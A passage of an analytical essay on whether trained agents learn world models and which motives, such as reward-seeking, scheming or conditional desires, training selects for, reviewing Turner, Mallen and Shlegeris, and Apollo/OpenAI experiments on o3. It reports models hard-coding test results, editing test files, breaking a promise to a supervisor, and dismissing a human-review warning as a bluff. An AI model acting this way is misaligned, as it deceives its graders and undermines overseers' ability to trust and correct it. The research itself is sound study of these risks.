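A varied set of goals can make a world model necessary, but a single demanding goal can also lead an agent to learn part of one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained only to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Parts of the network encoded how each move changes a position. The network used these parts to build plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and could drop a bad plan in favour of another. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) gives a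 similar example for skills. A robot arm trained towards a single goal state, without any rewards, learned to move its hand and then to push and pick up a block before it had ever put the block in the right place.

### Later versions of the theorem

Richens and colleagues assume that a single limit on an agent's failure rate holds for every goal up to a given depth. In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned goals of greater depth $n$.

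Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the assumption is unrealistic. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent does worse. They therefore consider one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition. If the agent has a failure rate $\delta$ below 0.5 on these goals, the error for a transition with probability $p$ is at most

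$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this bound is about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101, compared with 0.24 and 0.07 for the original bound. But the second term doesn't shrink with depth, so the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 530.

In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze at transitions that their method had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that it had not. The agent reliably unlocked the door but often got stuck in loops on its way to write. The agent planned its route on an explicit, incomplete map, so the demonstration shows that the method can find the reliable parts of a known world model. It isn't evidence that agents without an explicit model learn one. The method also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which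 transitions to certify.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops two other assumptions, that the agent chooses its actions deterministically and that it observes the whole state. For randomised policies, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that answers every either-or question by flipping a coin achieves at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing about the environment. The error bound is also looser. For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101 but about 0.59 at depth 11, which is no better than guessing.

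### How far this applies to language models

In single-turn training, where the whole response is one action, every goal is a one-step goal, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model. Treating each token as an action provides more steps, but the transitions are trivial, since each action just appends its token to the text. A policy could model this process perfectly without containing any information about the world that the text describes.

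Long tasks with tools and users are closer to the theorem's setting, but they still differ from it because the agent can't observe everything, such as what a user is thinking. The extension to partly hidden environments covers these tasks only if the goals refer to the true state, including the parts the agent can't see. An agent could then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, as they do when a grader judges only the transcript, even an optimal agent may not need a model of the underlying environment.

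Language models also learn a great deal about the world from text before reinforcement learning starts. If a trained model can predict how a tool or a user will respond, it may have learned to do so mostly from that text rather than from the variety of instructions in its reinforcement learning.

### An attempt to redirect an agent with a fixed reward

If variety affects what a network learns, a network that has always had the same reward might have no part that stores a goal and that someone could change. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find such a part in a network of about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earned rewards for a fixed list of achievements that required gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. It received no instruction about which to pursue.

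The author first used linear probes, simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were accurate, but so were probes that used only the game's input to the network. The agent's surroundings and inventory often made its next action obvious, so the accuracy was not evidence that the network stored a goal. The author then tried to steer the agent by changing its internal activity along the directions the probes had found, but this didn't make it pursue other goals.

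Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights, then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. For the most part, copying the weights for two rewards at once made the agent pursue both.

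The post interprets these results as evidence that the agent learned separate reflexes for particular goals, which can be strengthened or weakened, rather than a general planner that could serve any goal. The results fit that interpretation, but linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. The weight changes came from further training on each new reward, so they show that a small change can redirect the agent, but not that the original network had a replaceable goal.

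The study had no comparison agent trained on the same game with varying instructions, so it can't show that the fixed reward was the cause. The post also mentions an earlier study of a maze-solving network that tracked the location of a piece of cheese. In that study, editing an internal representation did change the agent's behaviour. Its reward was fixed too, but it had to work out where to go from its input, much as a language model has to work out what to do from its prompt.

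### Capacities and motives

Fixed and instructed goals differ in how they affect learning, as well as in how one represents the state. When an agent trains on many goals, a failed attempt at one can serve as a successful example of another. If the goals take enough steps to reach, the policy must also contain information about the environment that a single goal might not require.

These differences in capacity don't determine what a trained model will use its capacities for. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't even show that an agent plans with the world model its policy contains. The two models that read about a misprint in the answer key could have exactly the same knowledge of numbers, instructions and graders. Both could predict that the grader would reward 4, and one would still answer 3.

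## Different motives that fit the same reward

The last step in the argument against a deep contrast between games and language models was to infer the same kind of motive from the same kind of training objective. That inference would be valid if a system trained to raise its expected reward always ended up wanting reward. A chess program and a language model would then both want a high score, and would use a board position or a prompt only to work out how to get one.

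### What reward does to a model

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that many people took this premise for granted and that it does not hold in general. His argument starts with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO, where reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations by strengthening the computations that favoured them. Because the word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys, Turner proposes thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater" instead.

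Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button that triggers a training update each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot succeeds by spotting rubbish, gripping it and finding the bin, so training strengthens the computations that do those things. Later the robot learns what the button does and that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that, so it could understand the button perfectly and still go on collecting rubbish.

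Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. If an agent already chooses some actions because it expects them to bring reward, the updates will strengthen that way of choosing too. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing it without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

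Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest expected reward, but this doesn't prove that the trained agent pursues reward. Turner argues that such theorems rely on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as thorough exploration. For example, an agent that never presses its own reward button never gets an update for pressing it. Even if training met those conditions, the theorems would only describe the agent's actions, not its motives. Agents with different motives can follow the same optimal policy in training, as with the two models that read about a misprint.

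The main objection to Turner is that training should eventually favour reward-seeking. A system that understands its situation will score at least as well by choosing whatever it expects the grader to reward as by trying to complete the task, and better wherever the two differ. Suppose one training prompt in a hundred discloses a misprint in the answer key, and the grader follows the misprinted key. A model that always gives what the prompt asks for then averages a reward of 0.99, while a model that follows the key averages 1. Training favours the second model, as long as the misprinted answer turns up often enough to be reinforced.

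This pressure is real, and few graders are accurate enough to remove it. But it favors answering 4 on the prompts that disclose a misprint, and a narrow habit of following notes about misprints would earn the extra hundredth just as well as a general desire for reward would.

### Turner's restatement

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results into their code, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered that "reward hacking", the usual name for such behaviour, covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution that passes the checks. In *reward optimisation*, it acts to maximise the reward signal itself, in the extreme case by tampering with the computation that produces it. Turner argues that nearly all the observed cheating is specification gaming.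 A model that hard-codes test results may aim to make its program pass without aiming to increase the reward sent to the learning algorithm.

In the restatement, Turner also withdraws a 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before an agent knew what reward was. That may hold for a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its first reinforcement-learning update. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur in some of its earliest rewarded responses. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

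Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should answer 4" in its reasoning may not be a reward optimiser. Its goal might be the reward itself, or it might be using the reward as a clue to what the user wants.

Turner argues convincingly against the view that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but doesn't show how often training produces them in practice.

### What selection on behaviour leaves open

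Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model approaches that question by asking which motives would cause themselves to survive training. It treats a motive as a pattern in the network that favours actions it expects to bring about some outcome. If those actions earn reward, training gives the pattern more influence over what the model does. For the odd-and-even agent, the relevant causes and effects form a chain:

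correct answer → reward → influence over the model's behaviour once it is in use → long-term results

A motive aimed at any point on this chain can earn full reward. Some motives aim at causes of reward, such as giving an odd number when the prompt asks for one. No single motive of this kind would do well everywhere, but the right mixture would. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a mixture a "kludge". *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward itself, or at the influence it brings. *Schemers* aim at something further along the chain, such as wealth or power in ten years, and need to get through training to have a chance at it.

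All of these motives would lead a capable model to cheat wherever cheating earns more reward, so seeing a model cheat tells us little about why it does. Mallen later clarified this point by comparing it with human evolution. Desires for status, children and new knowledge all helped some of our ancestors to have descendants, but they now lead people to live very different lives.

When several motives fit the same reward, other factors determine which one a model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence in Bayesian statistics, where the conclusion also depends on how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. A single goal that covers every situation may take less of the network to represent than thousands of separate habits, but habits are quicker to apply because the model doesn't have to work out what would earn reward. A vast range of long-term goals would give a model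 reason to perform well in training, which is an argument for expecting it to learn one of them. One reader objected, rightly it seems, that the number of possible goals is uninformative without an account of which goals networks tend to learn.

There is also reason to expect training to select against long-term goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer needs extra machinery to pursue reward only when doing so serves its long-term goal. If that goal and reward never conflict in training, the machinery does nothing useful and may disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

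The selection model has acknowledged gaps. It leaves out a system's reflection on its own goals, which Mallen thinks might be the main influence. It also does not account well for accidents of timing. If a model is caught using a trick early on and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward.

### Two ways to want something "if asked"

Saying that the odd-and-even agent wants to give an odd number if asked for one could mean two things. The agent might want to give an odd number only when asked for one, or it might always want to be such that, if asked for an odd number, it gives one. An agent that can influence what people ask may behave differently in the two cases.

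The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an *object* and a *condition*. Suppose you want an ice cream later if you still feel like one. The object is that you have the ice cream, and the condition is that you still feel like it. If you no longer feel like it, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated but *cancelled*. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their article, reports that they compare this to a conditional bet, which is called off if its condition fails, so nobody wins or loses. An ordinary desire also has a condition, but one that always holds.

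Another motive is a desire that an if-then statement be true, such as "if the prompt asks for an odd number, the model gives one." In elementary logic, this statement is false only when the prompt asks for an odd number and the model gives something else.

| What happens | Desire for an odd number, conditional on the request | Desire that the if-then statement be true |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for an odd number, answers 3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
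| Asked for an odd number, answers 4 | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| Never asked for an odd number | Cancelled | Satisfied |

In single-turn training, where a response can't affect the prompt, the two desires lead to the same answers. But suppose the model can prevent the request, and it gets one in ten odd-number requests wrong. Answering makes the if-then statement true 90% of the time, while preventing the request always makes it true, so an agent that wanted only for the statement to be true would prevent the request.

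Ferrero's *Conditional Intentions* (2009) discusses a similar case, in which a nurse intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive. If the intention were only to make the if-then statement true, the nurse could carry it out by killing the patient. Ferrero doesn't think this example is conclusive, because the nurse's professional duties would make killing unacceptable however we understand the intention. A more general reason to reject this reading is that an intention to change the dressing should move the nurse towards changing it, whereas wanting the if-then statement to be true gives no more reason to change the dressing than to prevent the condition from being met. Ferrero concludes that if the patient dies, the intention becomes moot and has not been carried out.

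Preventing the condition doesn't prove that an agent wants the if-then statement to be true. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Masetto intends to beat the Don if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Ferrero notes that Masetto can also try to prevent the attempt, because he has a separate and stronger wish that it not happen. A model that discouraged odd-number requests might likewise have some other motive, such as finding them tedious or risky.

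### What a cancelled desire is worth

An agent with a conditional desire may still care what people ask of it. *Desires with Presuppositions* considers a natural way for a utilitarian to count desires, in which satisfied desires have positive value, frustrated ones negative value and cancelled ones none. If we score these as 1, −1 and 0, a model that gets 90% of odd-number requests right has an expected score of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per request. An agent that maximised its total score would therefore try to get people to make these requests. If it were right only 30% of the time, its expected score would be −0.4 per request, and it would try to stop people from making them.

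A neutral agent would need a conditional desire, one that ranks the possible answers to a request without comparing receiving the request with not receiving it. Single-turn training specifies only this kind of ranking, since adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the ranking unchanged. The reward therefore fits a conditional desire quite well. The trained model could still care which prompts it gets, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages such a preference.

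The same blog post argues that McDaniel and Bradley use the idea of cancellation too freely. They had suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting your friend Bob to be happy, applies only if fulfilling it wouldn't have terrible consequences. The post replies that someone who gives up Bob's happiness to save a billion lives still wants him to be happy. The desire is outweighed, and the person will be sorry about Bob. Bradley conceded this in the comments.

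The difference could matter for a model that reads about a misprint and answers 4. If its desire to give an odd number was only outweighed, the model should satisfy both aims when it can, perhaps by answering "3, though your key has 4" once it can write more than one digit. If the desire was cancelled, the model has no reason to mention 3.

### Whether conditional desires are a separate kind

McDaniel and Bradley support their account partly with examples like that of Tom, who is hungry, loses his appetite and goes to bed without eating. It sounds wrong to say that his earlier desire was frustrated, so they conclude that a desire can have a third status besides satisfied and frustrated. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, replies that the example relies on an ambiguity in "satisfied". A desire to eat can be satisfied in the sense that the person eats, or in the sense that the desire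 ends in the normal way, when food takes the hunger away. Tom's desire was satisfied in neither sense. If "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", his desire was frustrated, and the example gives no reason to add a third status.

Shaw's objection weakens one argument for the account, and Shaw allows that there may be others. The objection also concerns desires that depend on their own survival, as Tom's does. It doesn't directly apply to a desire that depends on a prompt, because the prompt is outside the agent.

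Conditional desires might still be reducible to ordinary ones. The linguist von Fintel's slides, *Conditional desires*, include another example with odd and even numbers. Dawn has bet on 8 and 11 at roulette. If the number is odd, she wants it to be 11, and if it is even, she wants it to be 8. One theory is that "if" restricts the possibilities over which her desire ranks outcomes. Another is that she wants a conditional statement to be true, but one of an unusual kind that is neither true nor false when its condition fails. Von Fintel leaves the choice open. On either theory, an even number does nothing to satisfy Dawn's wish for 11, and the earlier odd-and-even case depends only on this point.

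Dawn's two conditional wants presumably come from one unconditional desire to win money. If she had also bet on 20, we could predict a new conditional want without asking her. A language model's conditional wants might or might not share a common source in this way.

### Five candidates

Five kinds of motive would each give the odd-and-even agent a perfect score:

- A *standing desire to do what is asked*. The aim is the same in every episode, and the prompt supplies the details.
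- *Many conditional desires*, such as one for an odd number if the prompt asks for it and another for an even number if the prompt asks for that, with no more general desire behind them.
- A *desire for the grader's approval*. The model answers 3 because it expects 3 to score.
- A *bundle of habits*. The word "odd" sets off the answer 3, and no outcome guides the choice.
- A *long-term aim served by complying*. The model wants something that it can get only later, and good answers keep it in use until then.

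Real models may well have mixtures of these motives. Redwood Research also distinguishes varieties of them: wanting reward for the whole episode, wanting the reward that follows a particular action, and wanting to be the model that developers deploy. The first two lead to identical behaviour when there is a single undiscounted reward at the end of each episode. A model that wants to be deployed might be harder to detect. If developers honestly offered a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting, one that wanted reward now would accept, even though this would alert the developers, while one that wanted to be deployed would decline.

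It is also unclear when a conditional desire begins. Ferrero distinguishes an intention a person already has for certain circumstances from one the person will form if those circumstances arise. The first kind exists before the circumstances do, so it can give the person a reason to prepare. Similarly, a model with conditional desires might use spare time before any prompt arrived to prepare for both requests. If the prompt creates the desire, as in "each prompt gives the model a new goal", the model would have nothing to prepare for until the prompt arrived.

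The condition may also be uncertain. A prompt with a typing error might make it only likely that the user wants an odd number. In *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes*, Lennertz (2021) examines attitudes with this kind of condition, such as intending to go to a baseball game if a certain pitcher is likely to play. He suggests that they look different from ordinary conditional attitudes.

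### What each candidate predicts

The candidate motives lead to different behavior in situations that training may never have included. In the table, the new instruction is "give a prime number". If the model gives a number, that number can still only be 3 or 4, and 3 is correct.

| Motive | The instruction is new | It changes from "odd" to "even" before the answer | The model can choose its prompt | The prompt asks for an odd number but says the key accepts only 4 | There is no instruction |
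|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing desire to do what is asked | 3 | 4 | No preference if it can do both | 3 | Waits, or asks what to do |
| Many conditional desires | No desire applies, so 3 or 4 | 4, if each desire lapses with its request | No preference | 3 | No desire applies |
| Desire for approval | 3, as the likelier to score | The answer it expects the grader to accept | The prompt with the higher expected reward | 4 | Tries to guess what a grader would like |
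| Bundle of habits | Whatever the most similar training prompt sets off | Depends on which cue is stronger | None, beyond any habit of choosing | Probably 3 | Its most practised answer |
| Long-term aim | 3, while complying helps | 4, while complying helps | The prompt that helps the aim more | The answer that better protects its position | Pursues the aim if it sees an opening |

An agent that only wanted the two if-then statements to be true would differ from the others in the column on choosing a prompt. It would choose a blank prompt if one were available, because a blank prompt makes both statements true with no risk of error.

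The standing desire and the conditional desires differ clearly only when the instruction is new. Language models follow many instructions that nobody trained them on, so a long list of unconnected desires can't plausibly explain everything they do. But each conditional desire could cover many prompts. A model could have one for programming tasks and another for conversation, and together these would cover most new requests.

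"What is asked" can be read in more than one way. A user who mentions that the answer key accepts only 4 might be hinting that 4 would be welcome. A model aiming to do what the user meant could then answer 4, as would a model seeking approval. When the instruction changes, a model aiming to fulfill the original request would still answer 3.

Each prediction also depends on what the model believes. A model that thinks the note about the misprint is false will answer 3 even if it cares only about its score. Redwood Research raises the same problem for honest offers, which a reward-seeking model may well not trust. Redwood is also uncertain what a reward-seeker would do when it sees nothing that resembles a reward, and suggests that such a model might act as though it were still in training.

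The long-term aim is the hardest motive to test for, because most of its predictions depend on what the model thinks would advance it. For example, a model that answers 3 despite the misprint might have calculated that an honest answer would make a better impression.

### Characters learned from text

A language model's motives may come more from its earlier training on text than from reward. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a model that learns to predict text must learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. Developers then train it to continue dialogues in which one speaker is an AI assistant. On this view, later training, including reinforcement learning, refines the assistant's character but doesn't fundamentally change what kind of thing it is. We can discuss the assistant's goals much as we discuss Hamlet's, though the network that produces the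 character may be nothing like a person.

The view explains why training on a narrow task can have wide effects. A character that cheats at programming would probably do other bad things too, so rewarding the cheating makes all of these behaviors more likely. Cheating is weaker evidence of bad character when the prompt asks for it, just as bullying is when a child is acting in a school play.

The persona view mainly explains where a motive comes from, and under it the assistant could have almost any of the five motives. Fiction and online discussion contain many people who like to help and many exam candidates who only want marks, and both would answer 3 to "give an odd number".

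The penalised objective gives a rough idea of how training would shift the balance between them. Suppose that, before reinforcement learning, a model plays a helpful character 80% of the time, a mark-seeking one 15% of the time and a careless one that answers at random 5% of the time. Suppose training adjusts only these shares, with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.5. It multiplies each share by $e^{\bar r/\beta}$, where $\bar r$ is the character's average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If the helpful and mark-seeking characters both average 1 and the careless one averages 0.5, the new shares are about 83%, 15% and 2%. Training has removed most of the carelessness but left the ratio of the helpful share to the mark-seeking share unchanged.

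If one prompt in a hundred discloses a misprint, the helper's average reward is 0.99. The ratio then moves towards the mark-seeker by a factor of only $e^{0.01/0.5}$, or about 1.02. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the factor would be about 2.7. So the characters available at the start matter a great deal when $\beta$ is high, and less as a lower $\beta$ gives small differences in reward more weight.

This calculation assumes that training can only select among existing characters, which the persona view leaves uncertain. Anthropic is confident that the view captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but not that it is complete. Later training might also give the network goals separate from those of any character. Anthropic notes that the scale of this training grew substantially in 2025 and expects the growth to continue, which could make the view less accurate for later models.

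### Doubts about desire, and a criterion

Language models may have no desires for any of these accounts to describe. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. But desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Models behave in some games as though they had plans, but it isn't clear that their output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein wrote before the expansion of training that Anthropic describes, and the answer may differ between models.

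The doubt is most serious for the bundle of habits, which is hardly a desire. If a model answers 3 to a prompt in English and 4 to the same prompt in French, it makes little sense to ask what it was aiming at. The example also shows that the other four candidates have to add an aim to the habits.

A motive, as defined here, is a disposition, so it doesn't require consciousness or feelings. Philosophers of desire use dispositions similarly. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) rely on the idea that agents are disposed to satisfy their desires, so an agent's dispositions are evidence of what it desires. This suggests that two models differ in motive if they would act differently in some possible situation, whether or not it came up in training, and what they aim at explains the difference.

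Without the second part, any difference in behaviour would count. One model might answer 3 despite the misprint only because it can't read the note's language. To rule this out, a tester can vary what the model believes about the grader while holding the request constant. A model motivated by approval should give whichever answer it believes is in the key, 3 or 4, however it learns what the key says. It should ignore the key if it learns that nobody will grade the answer. A habit triggered by the word "misprint" would not appear when the note used other words.

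The second part also keeps the idea of a motive from becoming empty. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that their definition can fit any behaviour, since we can always credit a model with a separate motive for each thing it does. They find this useful because it lets them treat goals and habits in a single framework. But a list of separate motives doesn't predict what the model will do in a new case, because each new behaviour has to be added to it. An aim explains a model's behaviour only if it predicts new cases.

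Under the criterion, two models have the same motive if they would behave alike in every possible situation, even if only one contains an internal representation of reward, though someone might object that this difference gives them different motives. Looking inside a network is still valuable because what it contains can show how the model would act in situations nobody has tried.

Most of these situations have no counterpart for AlphaZero's chess network, which has no input for instructions or for information about the scoring. We can still ask whether it aims at winning or only has habits that usually win, for example by studying unusual positions where those habits lose. But a desire to win and a desire to do what is asked would always lead it to play the same way, because its input can't include a request to do anything other than win.

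## Experiments that tell the motives apart

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Its reward was as fixed as the reward in chess, but its training scores couldn't show whether it was trying to reach the coin or just the right-hand end of the level.

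An experimenter can tell those two motives apart by moving the coin. With a language model, the experimenter can instead change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the request the same.

### Giving a model a belief about its grader

The simplest way to change the belief would be to put the grader's preference in the prompt, like the note about a misprint. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, give two reasons against this. The preferences they wanted to test were false and often odd, so a model that read them in a prompt might not believe them. A capable model might also think the note is a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In one of their transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

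They used *synthetic document fine-tuning* instead. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and forum threads set in a world where some claim is true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text. The documents described what graders and people prefer, but never how an AI system responds to those preferences, so that the model couldn't just copy the response. The claims concerned three matters of Python style with no correct answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

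In early attempts, each model learned about only one party's preference, which made the results impossible to interpret. A model that learns that graders like double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and switch to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that EU law favoured a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted that style.

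The final design therefore sets the grader against one other party and trains two copies of the model on opposite claims. For quotation marks, three simple motives would have these effects:

| Motive | Copy A: grader prefers double, users prefer single | Copy B: grader prefers single, users prefer double | Gap in use of double quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the grader's approval | Double | Single | +100 points |
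| Wants to give users what they like | Single | Double | −100 points |
| Has a habit of using double quotes | Double | Double | 0 |

Let $p_1$ be how often a style feature appears in the code of the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the code of the copy that learned the reverse. The raw gap is $p_1 - p_2$. Højmark and colleagues mostly report it in log-odds:

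$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

On this scale, a rise from 89% to 99% counts for about six times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, so a real effect stays visible even for a feature that a model almost always shows. A positive gap means the model acts in line with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. On one feature, for instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards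 the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that a gap near zero is hard to interpret.

### The gap over one training run

The main subject was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from successive stages of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

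They then measured the style of the copies' code on 14 coding evaluations. Four were ordinary coding tests or had a dilemma attached, and ten placed the coding in scenarios such as falsifying a compliance report. Averaged over all 14, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew in the grader's favour from the early checkpoint to the late one, with a probability above 99.9% in each case. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. But on a set of realistic programming exercises, the probability that the grader's gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the other party.

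The later checkpoint might just be better at remembering the documents. It did mention them more often in its reasoning, even when the reasoning was equally long. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten added tasks, this filter discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's responses, which weakens the check. The gap might also grow because a model with more coding experience links code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so.

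Other evidence from the same training run supports the same conclusion. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined what the model wrote in its reasoning. On alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Reasoning about graders and oversight in general also increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one environment it increased steadily while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts are examples of such reasoning. Measurements of behaviour are less open to that objection, because they don't depend on how someone reads a transcript.

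OpenAI reports that successful cheating remained very rare in training throughout this period. If that is right, rewarded cheating probably can't explain most of the growth. The growth fits better with the idea that thinking about the grader helps a model work out what an ambiguous task requires, so that thinking is rewarded even when the model solves the task honestly.

### A promise to a supervisor

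Code style is a good neutral measure, but the requests in these tasks don't specify a style. A model with the sole objective of fulfilling requests would have no reason to prefer either style, so it could follow the grader while still doing what it was asked. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which following the grader meant breaking a commitment.

In this test, the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep the promise and report that the task is impossible, or break the promise and finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

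| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the leadership wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only those responses might conclude that it valued honesty. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified a regulatory report, also had a small gap early in training and a large one late.

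The difference between the two copies is better evidence than either copy's rate alone, because the documents affected honesty whichever belief about the grader they taught. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents. At the late checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke it about as often as the model had before, and the other copy broke it far less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in general. The difference does not show whether the late checkpoint had assumed all along that its grader rewarded finishing.

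These results favour a desire for approval over a standing desire to do what is asked. They also count against a set of narrow habits, because the documents contained no examples of an AI model breaking a promise, and no note in the prompt could have set off a habit. They don't rule out a long-term aim that complying would serve, since a model with such an aim would also want to satisfy its grader.

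### An odd number, and a grader that rewards even ones

One of the o3 transcripts closely resembles the two-prompt example in earlier sections. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray-looking block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

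This is what a desire for approval predicts, but it is only one transcript, chosen as an illustration. Across a wider set of tests with clues about grading in the prompt, two of the o3 checkpoints took the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, so a visible clue was usually not enough to produce that action.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more systematic version in which the instruction and a hint about reward call for numbers of opposite parity. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3 did. It still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt made clear that doing so would be misaligned, and when the prompt warned that humans would review the reasoning behind any such answer. In some of these cases, the model reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

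In one variant, the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded the hint step by step in its reasoning and then followed it. A habit triggered by the word "reward" couldn't explain this, because the word no longer appeared. A general desire to do what the user really wants is harder to rule out, because the model sometimes convinced itself that the tester intended it to find the hint, in which case following it would be a form of obedience.

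These results bear on Alex Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce models that reliably choose reward over the task. A model that breaks a promise to finish its work isn't a counterexample, because it gets both the reward and a completed task. Answering 4 to a request for an odd number is closer to a counterexample, because the model gives up the task for the reward. But the late checkpoint didn't do this reliably, so its behavior doesn't meet Turner's definition.

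### Models that learned to cheat

The contrastive test can also be used to ask whether cheating comes from a narrow trick or from a wider interest in the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on one style feature, averaging over the three parties opposed to the grader:

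| Model | Gap before training to cheat | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to change its loops or quotation marks when it learned what graders prefer, so the first model seems to have acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders. The evidence for the second model is weaker, and the documents suited that model less well because they were about OpenAI, which didn't make it. Two models are too few to establish that cheating usually has this effect.

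### Wanting approval, or wanting something that approval brings

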